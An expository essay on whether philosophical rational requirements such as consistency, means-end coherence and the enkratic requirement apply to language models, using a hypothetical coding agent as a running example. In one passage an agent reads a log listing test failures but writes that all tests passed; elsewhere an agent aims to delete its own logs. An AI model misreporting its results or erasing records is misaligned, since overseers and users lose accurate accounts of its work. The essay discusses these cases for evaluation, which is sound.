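# Applying rational requirements to the reasoning of AI systems

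## Rational requirements, reasons and language models

A rational requirement is a rule about how a thinker's beliefs, intentions and preferences should fit together. A familiar one forbids believing both something and its opposite. Philosophers developed these rules for people, but some philosophers and computer scientists now ask whether they also apply to AI systems, chiefly language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) give a practical reason to ask. People explain and predict one another largely by treating one another as rational, and it is unclear whether that method works on a machine.

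Suppose a company uses a coding agent to maintain an app. (A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it edit files and run commands.) The agent writes that the tests must pass before the release and that it will release the new version today. It then writes an eleven-step plan for the day that doesn't include running the tests.

A critic could say that the agent's attitudes clash. It apparently intends to release the app today, believes that the release depends on the tests, and does not intend to run them. (We assume that it does not expect anyone else to run them.) The critic can say this without knowing anything about the app or whether testing it is worth the trouble.

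A different critic could say that the agent ignores good reasons. Suppose the last version crashed on half of all phones, and the agent has just read the crash reports. Those reports are a strong reason to test, regardless of what the agent has written about tests.

The agent can resolve one complaint without resolving the other. If it drops its view that the tests must pass, the clash disappears, but the crash reports are still there. If it gives up on releasing today instead, the clash also disappears, and no users get a broken app.

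### Attitudes and reasons

In philosophy, an attitude is a mental state towards some content. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, uses *it is hot outside* as an example of such content. Someone might believe it, want it to be true, or give it a probability of one half. That probability is a credence, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly someone believes something. Intentions and preferences are also attitudes.

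An observer learns little from the content of an AI system's state alone. An engineer who found only the concept *earthquake* active inside a system could not tell whether the system believed an earthquake had happened or had an earthquake as its goal, which are very different states. Chalmers accepts that words like "belief" carry connotations from the human case, and points out that engineers already use less loaded counterparts, such as "model" and "goal".

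A normative reason is "a consideration that counts in favour of" acting in a certain way, as T. M. Scanlon puts it (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, 2016). There are also normative reasons for believing and intending. Reasons can conflict. For example, the fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, but the fact that it will embarrass someone may be a stronger reason not to. A thinker also doesn't always act for the reasons that favour the act. A finance minister might introduce a sugar tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, even though the good reason for the tax is that it will reduce child obesity. Similarly, the coding agent could run the tests for a bad reason or for no reason.

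Thinkers can be unaware of some of the reasons that apply to them. In a well-known example from the philosopher John Broome, Lois does not know that the fish in front of her contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, yet it would be odd to call Lois irrational for eating it. Philosophers who tie rationality to reasons therefore usually count only possessed reasons, the ones that the thinker's own evidence makes available. The crash reports give the coding agent a possessed reason to test. It would not possess a reason that came from a bug in a file it cannot open.

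### Two standards, and the case of Ali

Substantive rationality means responding correctly to one's reasons, usually the reasons one possesses. People who bet their life savings on a horse race typically fall short of it, even if their attitudes fit together. Structural rationality means having attitudes that fit together, whatever reasons there are for each of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) illustrates the difference with a case adapted from the philosopher Daniel Fogal.

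Ali believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. If his evidence is anything like normal, he is already failing substantively, because nothing he has seen supports the idea that he is Superman. If he also believes that he cannot fly, something further has gone wrong. His evidence supports this new belief very well, but it does not fit with the other two.

Many epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge and belief) deny that Ali's beliefs about Superman give him a strong reason to believe that he can fly, so they don't explain this extra fault as ignoring such a reason. If beliefs gave reasons in this way, people could make an unsupported belief reasonable just by adopting other unsupported beliefs that entail it. Broome adds that any belief could even make itself reasonable, because every proposition entails itself. This argument is a good part of why many philosophers treat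 coherence as a separate standard, though they still dispute whether coherence or responding to reasons is fundamental.

Structural verdicts are also easier to reach than substantive ones. The encyclopedia's example is Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal might think he has good reasons only for his view of income taxes, and an anarcho-capitalist might think the reverse, but both can agree that his beliefs clash. They can do so without knowing his evidence, because believing *p* and believing not-*p* is a structural fault whatever *p* is. This is useful when assessing AI, because an outsider rarely knows much about the text a language model learned from. The fault normally lies in a combination of attitudes, although Broome suggests that a single belief of the form "*p* and not-*p*" is bad enough by itself.

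A rational requirement states one kind of fit as a rule that a thinker can satisfy or violate. Ali violates a requirement against inconsistent beliefs. The coding agent, if it has the attitudes that its words suggest, violates the means-end requirement, which forbids intending an end and believing that some means is necessary for it without intending the means. Other candidates on the encyclopedia's list include rules against preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, and against having credences that break the laws of probability, such as 0.6 that something is true and 0.41 that it is false. Some philosophers also recognise requirements to respond to reasons, which they call substantive.

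### Rational, irrational and arational

The coding agent violates a requirement only if requirements apply to it, and they may not. Hofweber and colleagues contrast a toaster with a person who has contradictory beliefs. The person is irrational because the requirements apply to her and she violates them, whereas the toaster is arational, which means that they do not apply to it. A toaster would pass any test for contradictory beliefs because it has no beliefs, so passing such a test does not by itself show that a system is rational. Failing one does not by itself show that a system is irrational either, since a notice board can display two contradictory notices without being irrational.

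A second ambiguity sits in the word "rational" itself. In AI research it is often just a term of approval for a system that does its job. Hofweber and colleagues, who cite a 1997 paper by the computer scientist Stuart Russell for this usage, call it the deflationary notion, or the thinner one. *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018) lists four versions of it that Russell distinguished:

- Perfect rationality is the capacity to generate the most successful behaviour possible, given certain background information.
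- Calculative rationality is the capacity, in theory, to compute the perfectly rational decision.
- Meta-level rationality is the capacity to select the best combination of computation and action.
- Bounded optimality is perfect rationality that takes account of limits on computing resources.

All four are based on maximising expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The values come from a performance measure.

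On any of these versions, an observer finds out whether a system is rational by scoring its behaviour, which may be laborious but doesn't require solving any puzzle about minds. The notion that Hofweber and colleagues call representational applies instead to internal states. It concerns whether the system has beliefs and similar states that represent the world, and whether its behaviour arises from them in the proper way. The structural and substantive standards both fall under this notion. A coding agent that shipped flawless releases for a year might be rational in the thin sense, but it could still be unclear whether anything inside it represented the app, the tests or the users.

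That is why only the representational sense raises a hard question, and Hofweber and colleagues think the answer matters a good deal. If something other than representational states produces an AI system's intelligent behaviour, people will have to explain and predict that behaviour quite differently from how they explain and predict human behaviour, and this will affect work on safety.

*Normative and Descriptive Rationality* objects to the thin usage on different grounds, arguing that defining rationality as mere utility maximisation, or as consistent preferences, loses the connection with reasons and reasoning. This objection seems fair, but the proposed remedy is harder to accept. The paper would call machines that merely maximise utility "ethical" and keep "rational" for something richer, yet a machine can maximise a quantity that has no moral content.

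### How a language model produces text

Whether a language model has internal states of the relevant kind depends partly on how developers make it and how it runs. A language model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Developers begin by pre-training the network on an enormous body of text. The network receives the start of a passage and predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

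Learning to predict text can teach a network about more than language. *Large Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), gives the examples "The square root of 4 is 2" and a sentence that ends with the name of the author of *A Room of One's Own*. A network that can reliably predict the last word of such sentences has learned some arithmetic and some literary history.

The trained network produces a next-token probability for each token in its vocabulary. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The system then samples, which means it picks one token at random in accordance with those probabilities. It adds that token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. If it picked "all", the most likely next token is "the", with a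 probability of 0.77. The system produces long answers by repeating this process many times.

The same question can get different answers on different runs unless the operator always selects the most likely token, so a single answer is one sample from many possible answers. The model's probabilities are also about text. The 0.44 for "all" is the probability of a token, not a credence, and inferring the strength of a belief from such numbers requires further argument.

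A base model, which has only been pre-trained, just continues text. Developers then fine-tune it by training it on examples of instructions with suitable responses and by using reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make outputs that earn a reward more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and developers use the ratings to train a second model, whose scores serve as the reward. For tasks such as mathematics and programming, developers can instead reward answers that pass a check for correctness. After fine-tuning, the next-token probabilities reflect both the patterns of the original text and whatever earned reward, which can be truthfulness but also brevity or elegance. Hofweber and colleagues treat this change as very important to whether models have beliefs.

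Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls them reasoning systems and the intermediate text a chain of thought. It illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and stays dry until it drowns. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube", suggesting that the white cube looks dark in coffee. A reasoning model went through the riddle line by line, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. The chain reads like a person thinking aloud, but the model still produces it one token at a time, as it does any other text. The answer can then draw on everything in the chain, which may or may not record what actually led to the answer.

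A model's context is the text it takes as input when it answers. It typically opens with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the system places before the user's words without showing them to the user. The conversation and the model's own output so far follow. In an agent, the surrounding software also adds files, command results and notes from earlier work. The coding agent received the crash reports this way. The context grows with every token, but the model's weights don't change during a conversation.

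Chalmers draws a roughly similar distinction between dispositional and occurrent attitudes. A sleeping person still has the dispositional belief that Paris is the capital of France, and a neural network would store such attitudes in its weights. Occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment, would appear in the network's activity as it processes a context.

Context makes clashes harder to identify. A model will probably write that it can fly if its system prompt begins "You are Superman", and that it can't if it doesn't have that prompt. These answers seem to clash in the way Ali's beliefs do, but the model gave them in two different contexts, whereas Ali has all his beliefs at once.

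### The evaluator's questions

Hofweber and colleagues ask, in this order, whether language models have the right kind of internal states, whether requirements of coherence apply to those states, and whether the models live up to the requirements that apply. An evaluator with an actual system to judge has more to settle, because somebody must also choose the requirement and measure the states. For the coding agent the questions are these:

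1. Which standard is in play: the fit among the agent's attitudes, or its response to the crash reports?
2. What exactly does the requirement forbid? It should not condemn an agent that expects a colleague to run the tests.
3. Is the agent subject to the requirement, or is it arational, like the toaster?
4. Which attitudes does it have? It wrote that the tests must pass, but a sentence in a log may not express a belief.
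5. Do those attitudes satisfy the requirement?
6. If they do not, what should the evaluator conclude? The agent may be irrational, but it is also possible that the measurement was faulty or that the context changed between one answer and the next.

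## Choosing the standard: reasons or coherence

The coding agent read crash reports that gave it a strong reason to run certain tests, then left those tests out even though it had called them necessary. Even if it really has the attitudes its words suggest, philosophers would disagree about what makes it irrational. On John Broome's account, only the clash among its attitudes could make it irrational. On the account that Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord defend, its irrationality depends on how it responded to the reasons it possessed. Alex Worsnip treats these as two separate kinds of fault, while Ralph Wedgwood denies that there are two kinds.

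### Why philosophers drew the distinction

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the current debate goes back to a number of works from the 1970s and 1980s, most of them about action rather than belief. Stephen Darwall's book *Impartial Reason* (1983) shows most clearly what was at stake. Darwall was attacking the view, very popular at the time, that all of a person's normative reasons depend on her desires or ends. One argument for that view runs roughly as follows:

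1. It is irrational not to intend the means that one believes one's end requires.
2. So anyone who does not intend those means is failing to respond to her reasons.
3. So a person's reasons depend strongly on her ends.

In Darwall's example, Jo intends to kill Jay as violently as she can and thinks that this would take a cleaver, but she does not intend to use one. Something is wrong with Jo's attitudes, apart from the wickedness of her plan. If her mistake is ignoring a reason, then her intention to kill Jay has given her a strong reason to use a cleaver. Anyone could then acquire strong reasons to do terrible things just by adopting terrible aims, a kind of result philosophers call bootstrapping.

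Darwall accepted the first step but rejected the move to the second. He argued that Jo violates a requirement of coherence, but that this requirement has no consequences for what she has reason to do. She could satisfy it by giving up the murder. The principles of decision theory require people to maximise expected utility given their credences and preferences. Darwall argued similarly that someone can break such a principle without thereby ignoring a reason.

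The same distinction is useful for evaluating AI systems. If an AI agent aims to delete its own logs but does not intend a step it believes is necessary, an evaluator can call the agent incoherent without implying that it has any reason to delete them.

### Coherence alone

Darwall's argument leaves open which of the two standards should be called "rationality". Broome uses the word for coherence alone, as T. M. Scanlon did in his earlier work. Neither denies that it matters what a person's reasons support, but they don't think this is a question about her rationality.

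Broome's main argument starts from the idea, stated in *Practical reason*, that a person's rationality is an intrinsic property of her mind. If so, two people whose minds are exactly alike must be equally rational. Philosophers express this by saying that rationality supervenes on the mind.

A person's reasons can depend on facts outside her mind. Suppose Lois does not know that her fish contains salmonella, and she has a twin whose mind matches hers in every detail but whose fish is clean. Lois has a decisive reason not to eat that her twin lacks, so if both eat, the twin does what her reasons support and Lois acts against hers. But because their minds are the same, neither can be more rational than the other. It seems to follow that rationality cannot consist in responding correctly to reasons.

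Broome finds some truth in the popular slogan that rationality consists in responding to reasons. He suggests that rational people respond to reasons as those reasons appear in their beliefs. He expresses this as the enkratic requirement, to intend what one believes one ought to do. Violating it is called akrasia. Lois would be akratic if she believed that she ought to leave the fish but did not intend to. But the enkratic requirement is a rule about how beliefs and intentions fit together, so Broome sees no need for a second kind of rationality.

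This account has trouble with people whose attitudes are coherent but poorly supported by the evidence. *Which Reasons?* (Fogal and Worsnip 2021) adapts Bernard Williams's case of someone who believes that a glass of petrol is a gin and tonic. In one version, the person ordered a gin and tonic, a barman served the glass, and the drink looks and smells right. In the other, the glass is in a car mechanic's garage, and the liquid looks and smells like petrol. Drinking it in the garage is irrational in a way that drinking it in the bar is not. Yet both drinkers believe that they have a gin and tonic and intend to drink it, and neither has attitudes that conflict. If rationality is only coherence, the two drinkers are equally rational.

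Broome answers that "rational" has never meant responding to reasons in ordinary English, and that philosophers invented this sense. Suppose that someone ought to do something but believes, on good though misleading evidence, that she ought not to. Broome doubts that any ordinary speaker would call it rational for her to do it. Fogal and Worsnip reply that nobody has to call it rational, because given her evidence, her reasons may well support not doing it. They also point out that Broome, in setting up the case, says there is nothing irrational about her false belief, since good evidence supports it, and so uses the word in the sense he rejects. People also call flat-earthers irrational without checking whether their beliefs are consistent.

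As a point about English, this seems decisive. It does less damage to Broome's theory of coherence, which could survive under a narrower name.

### Responding to possessed reasons

Kiesewetter and Lord hold that rationality consists in responding correctly to the reasons that one's evidence makes available. Fogal and Worsnip, who reject this as a complete account of rationality, use the two petrol cases to show why evidence is the right thing to look at. What a person has reason to do depends on whether one counts reasons relative to the facts, to her evidence or to her beliefs:

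| Reasons relative to | Disguised petrol in the bar | Obvious petrol in the garage |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | Don't drink | Don't drink |
| The drinker's evidence | Drink | Don't drink |
| The drinker's beliefs | Drink | Drink |

Only the middle row matches the judgement that the drinker in the garage is irrational and the drinker in the bar is not. It also fits Lois's case. Nothing in her evidence suggests salmonella, so she may be responding correctly to the reasons she possesses when she eats the fish. Her twin has the same evidence and is equally rational.

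The reply grants Broome that rationality depends only on the mind and adds that possessed reasons may depend only on the mind too. This addition is not trivial, and Kiesewetter defends it against Broome in *Rationality as reasons-responsiveness*. Suppose that a demon feeds someone false experiences that match an ordinary person's in every way. People tend to think that the victim is as rational as the ordinary person, even though nearly everything the victim believes is false. If evidence consisted only of facts about the world, the victim would have much less of it. *Rationality and Supervenience* (2020) argues that Broome has not shown that a reasons-based account must rate the victim as less rational, though it offers only a limited defence of such accounts. A more radical reply, which Broome (2020) labels "subjectivism about ought", is that what a person ought to do depends only on her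 mind. Lois's defenders don't need to accept this view, since they can admit that in one sense she ought to leave the fish.

Mark Schroeder's view might keep some of the bottom row as well, because it counts as reasons the contents of any state that presents its content as true. Such states include perceptual experiences and beliefs, such as the garage drinker's belief that the glass holds gin. Fogal and Worsnip object that this gives the wrong result in the garage. Given the smell, it would be irrational to intend to drink. Given the belief and a strong desire for a gin and tonic, it would also be irrational, in a sense, not to intend to drink. If all the reasons are weighed together, at most one of these can be irrational, because it is not irrational to fail to act on an outweighed reason. If the reasons balance, neither is irrational.

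### Explaining coherence by reasons

Philosophers who think rationality is only a matter of the reasons a thinker possesses need to explain why clashing attitudes always look irrational. Kiesewetter and Lord propose that a combination of attitudes is incoherent when, whatever the thinker's situation, at least one of them must lack sufficient reason. They count the absence of an attitude, such as not intending to run the tests, as something that reasons can support. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Kiesewetter's 2017 book, *The Normativity of Rationality*, credits the philosopher Niko Kolodny with an earlier form of this strategy.

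Contradictory beliefs are the easiest case. No body of evidence can sufficiently support both the belief that the app is safe and the belief that it is not, so anyone who holds both holds at least one without enough evidence. An observer can know this without seeing the evidence. Similarly, it seems that reasons could never together support intending an end, believing that a means is necessary for it, and not intending that means. On this proposal, incoherence is still more specific than ignoring reasons, since a person can hold a single unsupported belief without being incoherent.

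The proposal fails if every attitude in some incoherent combination can have sufficient support. Broome and Jonathan Way have each argued that this happens when an end is optional. Suppose your reasons permit but don't require you to go to the supermarket, and your evidence shows you must get on your bike to go. Then your reasons presumably also permit but don't require getting on your bike. Now suppose you intend to go and believe you must get on your bike to do so, but don't intend to get on it. Your reasons permit each of these states, but together the states are incoherent.

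Credences raise the same problem. Suppose your evidence permits a credence of either 0.60 or 0.61 in *p*. It then also permits the matching credences in not-*p*, 0.40 and 0.39. If you have a credence of 0.61 in *p* and 0.40 in not-*p*, each is permissible alone, but they add up to 1.01, and the laws of probability require them to add up to 1.

Kolodny and Lord answer the supermarket case by arguing that adopting an intention can change your reasons. Once you intend to go to the supermarket, your reasons require what they previously only permitted, so you now lack sufficient reason for not intending to get on the bike. This sounds like the bootstrapping that Darwall wanted to avoid, but the danger is limited because the reply is needed only for permissible ends. Jo already lacks sufficient reason to intend to kill Jay, so her combination of attitudes contains a fault whether or not that intention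 gives her a reason to use a cleaver. Defenders of the reply still have to explain why a permissible intention creates a reason when a murderous one does not.

Kiesewetter offers a different answer, drawing on Michael Bratman's work on planning. People who keep intentions that they won't carry out are liable to waste resources on them. For example, you might turn down a lunch invitation because of a shopping trip that you will never make. Your reasons to avoid such waste count against keeping the intention to go without intending to get on the bike. This is plausible for most human plans, but it is less clear that such intentions always waste something. An AI agent could hold an idle intention for two seconds and waste almost nothing, yet its attitudes would be just as incoherent.

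For credences, Lord suggests that adopting one credence can change one's reasons for the other. One could also deny that evidence ever permits two different precise credences in the same proposition. If the evidence supports exactly 0.60, 0.61 was never permissible. Or the evidence in such cases might support an imprecise credence, a range instead of a single number, so that 0.60 and 0.61 are not separate permissible options. These replies may work, but they make a simple verdict depend on a contested theory of evidence. Anyone can see that 0.61 and 0.40 add up to more than 1, but most people couldn't say whether the evidence for tomorrow's rain supports 0.60, 0.61 or something in between.

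Fogal and Worsnip believe that the proposal is false, but they also offer an objection about the number of faults that applies even if it is true. In their version of the Superman case, Ali is called Tom. His evidence doesn't support his belief that he is Superman. It does support his belief that he cannot fly, but that belief seems to add a second fault. On an account that counts only unsupported attitudes as faults, he still has just one.

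The difficulty is clearer in the case of Tom's brother Tim, who also believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly but, unlike Tom, concludes that he himself can fly. Tim has two beliefs that go against the evidence and Tom has one, so in that respect Tim is less rational. But Tim also seems more rational in another respect, because his beliefs fit together. Kiesewetter could answer that Tom's combination of beliefs, unlike Tim's, guarantees a failure to respond to reasons. But both brothers have in fact failed to respond to reasons, and it is hard to see why a guaranteed failure should be worse unless coherence matters for its own sake.

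### When requirements of coherence conflict

Coherence also has problems as a complete account of rationality. In *Rationality is not coherence*, Heinzelmann (2024) argues that it is sometimes impossible to meet all the requirements on Broome's list at once.

One of Heinzelmann's cases is Agamemnon, the commander of Greek legend, who has offended a goddess and must decide whether to sacrifice his daughter. He believes that, all things considered, he ought to sacrifice her, and he also believes that, all things considered, he ought to refrain. Heinzelmann says that these beliefs do not contradict each other. The contradictory of "he ought to sacrifice her" is "it is not the case that he ought to sacrifice her", which is a weaker claim than "he ought to refrain". Since Agamemnon believes that the choice is up to him, the enkratic requirement is that he intend to sacrifice her and also intend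 to refrain. Another of Broome's requirements forbids contradictory intentions, so Agamemnon will violate at least one requirement as long as he keeps his beliefs.

Her other case brings in a requirement about time, which Broome calls persistence of intention. Roughly, someone who has formed an intention must either keep it or reconsider the matter, unless something happens that cancels it. A dieter has to order at lunchtime for a banquet that evening. He believes that he ought to skip dessert, but he gives in and orders it. Changing the order would be a nuisance and would offend his boss, who is the host, so he also believes that he ought not to reopen the question. By dinnertime he is in a tangle:

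- The enkratic requirement tells him to intend to skip dessert, since he believes that he ought to.
- It also tells him to intend not to reconsider.
- Persistence of intention tells him to go on intending to have dessert unless he reconsiders.

He could resolve the conflict by dropping one of his beliefs about what he ought to do. But his evidence, such as the calorie count on the menu and the host's expectant look, may support all of them.

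In correspondence that Heinzelmann reports, Broome accepts that someone who believes she has conflicting obligations cannot be rational, but he does not think this counts against his account. Heinzelmann finds this harsh, since Agamemnon may have understood his situation correctly. She adds that Broome's account leaves people without guidance. Under it, her dieter is equally irrational whether he politely declines the dessert or smears it in the host's face. On an account based on reasons, these responses can differ in rationality, because someone can leave an outweighed reason unsatisfied and still be fully rational.

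The complaint about guidance matters less to evaluators, who want to judge thinkers rather than advise them. But they still need to tell better responses from worse ones, and a pass-or-fail verdict on coherence won't help them do that in the dieter's case. Heinzelmann mentions Nick Leonard's suggestion that people in such dilemmas should satisfy as many requirements as they can, but she worries that rules of this kind could themselves conflict. She also admits that reasons-based accounts may have to accept some dilemmas too.

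Agamemnon's case is also awkward for Kiesewetter and Lord. Suppose Heinzelmann is right that Agamemnon's evidence supports both beliefs, and that he responds adequately to his reasons when he finally decides on the sacrifice. He is then akratic, because he believes he ought to refrain but does not intend to, yet he has sufficient reason for each of these states. Anyone who accepts Heinzelmann's verdict must therefore either deny that Agamemnon is incoherent or give up, at least for akrasia, the proposal that incoherence always involves an unsupported attitude.

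### Two kinds of rationality, or one

Worsnip's view, which he calls dualism, is that coherence and responding to reasons are both genuine kinds of rationality, and neither reduces to the other. Tom and Tim are the best evidence for it, because it is natural to say that each is more rational than the other in one way. Fogal and Worsnip give a similar case about action. Talia intends to count the blades of grass in her garden, which gives her little pleasure and serves no purpose. She knows that to do this she has to keep track of the running total, but she doesn't intend to keep track because she can't be bothered. Her intention to count the grass is unreasonable, and her failure to intend the means is a second fault, even though she has no good reason to keep track of the total.

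Some philosophers resist dualism by explaining reasons in terms of coherence. On their view, a person has a reason to do something if she would be motivated to do it once her attitudes were coherent. But there is usually more than one way to make clashing attitudes coherent. Talia could start keeping track or abandon the grass, and the view leaves it unclear which she has reason to do. The idea is also hard to extend to reasons for belief.

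A more serious worry about dualism is that the two kinds of rationality might conflict, with nothing to determine which takes priority. Worsnip can answer part of this worry if coherence requirements only forbid combinations of attitudes and never require a particular attitude. Coherence then requires Tom to give up at least one of his beliefs, and his evidence determines which, so the two standards work together.

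This answer doesn't cover every case. A doctor's medical evidence might support a diagnosis while a normally reliable colleague wrongly persuades her that it doesn't. The colleague's testimony then supports believing that her evidence is too weak. Coherence seems to forbid her to believe both this and the diagnosis. Philosophers disagree about such cases, but Worsnip has argued that the two standards can really conflict in them. If so, a dualist can say only that the doctor will fail to meet one standard or the other.

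Wedgwood thinks that philosophers who separate reasons from coherence have drawn "a distinction without a difference". On his view, rationality concerns only the reasons that one's evidence supplies, and one's evidence depends on one's mental states. A person who ignores her evidence therefore has mental states that fit together badly, which is a kind of incoherence. For example, the drinker in the garage has an experience of smelling petrol that clashes with the belief that the glass holds gin.

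Fogal and Worsnip reply with an example set in August 2020, before the American presidential election. Suppose the evidence does not support a credence as high as 0.95 that Biden will be president the next year. One person mistakenly thinks the evidence supports 0.95 and adopts that credence. Another correctly judges that the evidence does not support 0.95 but adopts that credence anyway. Both have a credence that their evidence does not support, but only the second goes against her own assessment of it. Calling both incoherent hides this difference, and a critic who wanted to mark it would have to bring the distinction back under another name.

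They also point out that the two problems are corrected differently. A person with contradictory beliefs can drop either of them, but the drinker who smells petrol cannot bring his belief into line with his evidence by revising the smell. Contradictory beliefs also clash whatever they are about, whereas nobody can tell whether an experience supports a belief without looking at the content of both. These arguments convincingly defend the distinction. Wedgwood can still use "coherence" in his broader sense, but he will need another term for what Tim has and Tom lacks.

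### What the evaluator has to look at

If rationality is coherence alone, an evaluator of the coding agent needs to know only which attitudes it has. The crash reports matter only as evidence of what the agent believes.

If rationality is responding to possessed reasons, the evaluator also needs to know what evidence the agent had. Suppose that a bug in the testing software prints "all tests passed" when half of them failed, and one agent reads this line and releases the app. Another agent reads a log that plainly lists the failures, but writes that all the tests passed and releases the app. The first agent is like the drinker in the bar, and the second is like the drinker in the garage. Both appear to believe that the tests passed, so the evaluator could not tell them apart from a list of their attitudes, but could from a record of what each one read. In this respect an AI agent can be easier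 to assess than a person, because its operator can often record every file and message it received. What the model learned in training may also count as evidence, but that is much harder to reconstruct.

An evaluator who accepts the proposal of Kiesewetter and Lord can still use coherence tests as a quick first check. A clash would show that at least one attitude lacks sufficient reason, though not which one, and the evaluator could then examine the logs. If the supermarket case is a counterexample, the tests will sometimes detect a clash when every attitude has enough support. Passing the tests proves little on any view that takes reasons into account, since the agent that misreported its log would have passed.

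Wedgwood's view also requires the evaluator to examine attitudes and evidence together. He counts evidence as part of the thinker's mind, which raises a further question for a language model. A crash report in the context is part of the model's input, but it is not obvious that having it there is anything like a person's experience of reading it.

Dualism treats coherence and responsiveness to reasons as separate standards, so it calls for a separate result for each. Suppose developers train a model with one false belief about a drug to be more consistent, and it becomes consistent by adopting three more false beliefs that follow from the first. The model is now more coherent but responds worse to the medical evidence. A single score for rationality could go up or down depending on how the evaluator weighted the two standards. Even someone who rejects dualism has reason to report the results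 separately, because fixing inconsistent beliefs about the drug requires different changes from fixing beliefs that go against the studies the model was given.

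## Stating a requirement so that it can be tested

An evaluator testing for coherence has to say exactly which combinations of attitudes count as failures. Philosophers disagree about how to state even the most familiar requirements, and the wording can determine whether a system passes.

### The main candidates

The table lists six common candidate requirements and the combination of attitudes each one forbids. B(p) means that the thinker believes *p*, I(x) that she intends to do *x*, O(x) that she ought to do *x*, and a > b that she prefers *a* to *b*. The sign ¬ means "not", and → means "if … then".

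| Requirement | Forbidden combination | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | B(p), B(¬p) | Believing that the shop is open and that it is not |
| Closure under believed implication | B(p), B(p → q), ¬B(q) | Believing that it is Sunday and that the shop is shut if it is Sunday, but not that the shop is shut |
| Means-end coherence | I(e), B(m is necessary for e), ¬I(m) | Intending to make dinner and believing that this takes a trip to the shop, but not intending to go |
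| Enkratic requirement | B(O(x)), ¬I(x) | Believing that one ought to apologise, but not intending to |
| Its counterpart for belief and evidence | B(p), B(my evidence does not support p) | Believing that global warming is a hoax, and that one's evidence does not support this |
| Transitive preference | a > b, b > c, c > a | Preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea |

Philosophers use the term "epistemic akrasia" for a clash between a belief and one's own view of the evidence. Consistency also applies to larger sets of beliefs, such as Ali's three beliefs about Superman. Full transitivity is a little stronger than the formula in the table, since it also requires anyone who prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* to prefer *a* to *c*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions further candidates, including a rule against hoping for something one believes impossible. Probabilism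 would add rules for credences.

Formulas this short classify some people as irrational who have done nothing wrong. Lasonen-Aarnio (2021), in *Coherence as Competence*, gives the example of someone who intends to pick up a glass and knows that she has to flex her biceps to do it. She doesn't need to intend to flex them, because that happens automatically. Similarly, the coding agent doesn't need to intend to run the tests if the release software runs them on its own. A popular fix applies the requirement only when the thinker believes that *intending* the means is necessary. Lasonen-Aarnio objects that this leaves out too many cases. Someone might intend to be on time for a meeting and believe that she must leave now, without having any belief about whether she must intend to leave. If she forms no intention to leave, she still seems irrational.

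Fink (2023), in *The Essence of Structural Irrationality*, adds a similar condition to the enkratic requirement. If you believe that you ought to relax but know that intending to relax will make it harder, you aren't irrational for not intending to. Fink therefore counts people as akratic only if they also believe that they won't do what they ought to do unless they intend to. A tester can mostly avoid this problem by designing the scenario so that the tests won't be run unless the agent runs them, and by checking that the agent knows this.

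### Wide scope and narrow scope

The encyclopedia's example of the choice between wide and narrow scope is Ava, an environmental activist who has come to believe that she ought to end all human life. Suppose she doesn't intend to do it. She is akratic, but what does rationality require of her? If R(…) means "rationality requires that …", there are two ways to write the enkratic requirement:

- Narrow scope: B(O(x)) → R(I(x))
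- Wide scope: R(B(O(x)) → I(x))

On the narrow-scope version, if Ava believes that she ought to end human life, rationality requires her to intend to do so. On the wide-scope version, rationality requires only that she either intend to do so or not believe that she ought to. The wide-scope version is symmetric because she can comply by forming the intention or by giving up the belief, while the narrow-scope version is asymmetric because she can comply only by forming the intention.

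The versions also differ in what follows from them. The narrow-scope version and the fact that Ava has her belief entail, by elementary logic, that rationality requires her to intend to end human life. Philosophers say that this requirement detaches. It doesn't detach from the wide-scope version without the further principle that if *p* is true and rationality requires that *p* → *q*, then rationality requires *q*. Few philosophers accept that principle.

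Detachment is the best argument for wide scope. If people also have reason to do what rationality requires, the narrow-scope version implies that Ava has a reason to intend mass murder just because she has adopted a crazy belief. This is the bootstrapping that Darwall wanted to avoid in the case of Jo and the cleaver. A defender of narrow scope can avoid this result by denying that people always have reason to be rational, as Kolodny does, but it still sounds wrong to say that Ava would be irrational if she came to her senses.

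The best argument for narrow scope is that the wide-scope version ignores the direction of reasoning. Suppose a man believes that he ought to repay a loan but doesn't intend to. If he forms the intention because of his belief, he is reasoning well. If he drops the belief merely because he doesn't intend to pay, he is rationalising, but the wide-scope version permits both responses equally. Defenders of wide scope answer that separate rules govern basing, the relation between an attitude and the considerations for which someone holds it. One such rule could forbid basing a belief about what one ought to do on the lack of an intention. This answer seems right, since it counts the debtor's rationalising as irrational without requiring Ava to become a murderer.

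In the coding-agent case, the same choice between wide and narrow scope arises for means-end coherence. At any one moment, an agent violates both versions if it intends an end but not the means it believes necessary for it, and otherwise it violates neither. The versions give different results when an evaluator points out the conflict and scores the agent's response. The agent could plan the tests, drop the release, or revise its belief that the tests are needed. Any of these responses passes a wide-scope test. Only planning the tests passes a narrow-scope test, because that test holds the agent to the intention and belief it started with.

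Test designers can adopt narrow scope without noticing. If their answer key lists "run the tests" as the only correct response, the agent would lose points for postponing the release, which could be the best response to the crash reports.

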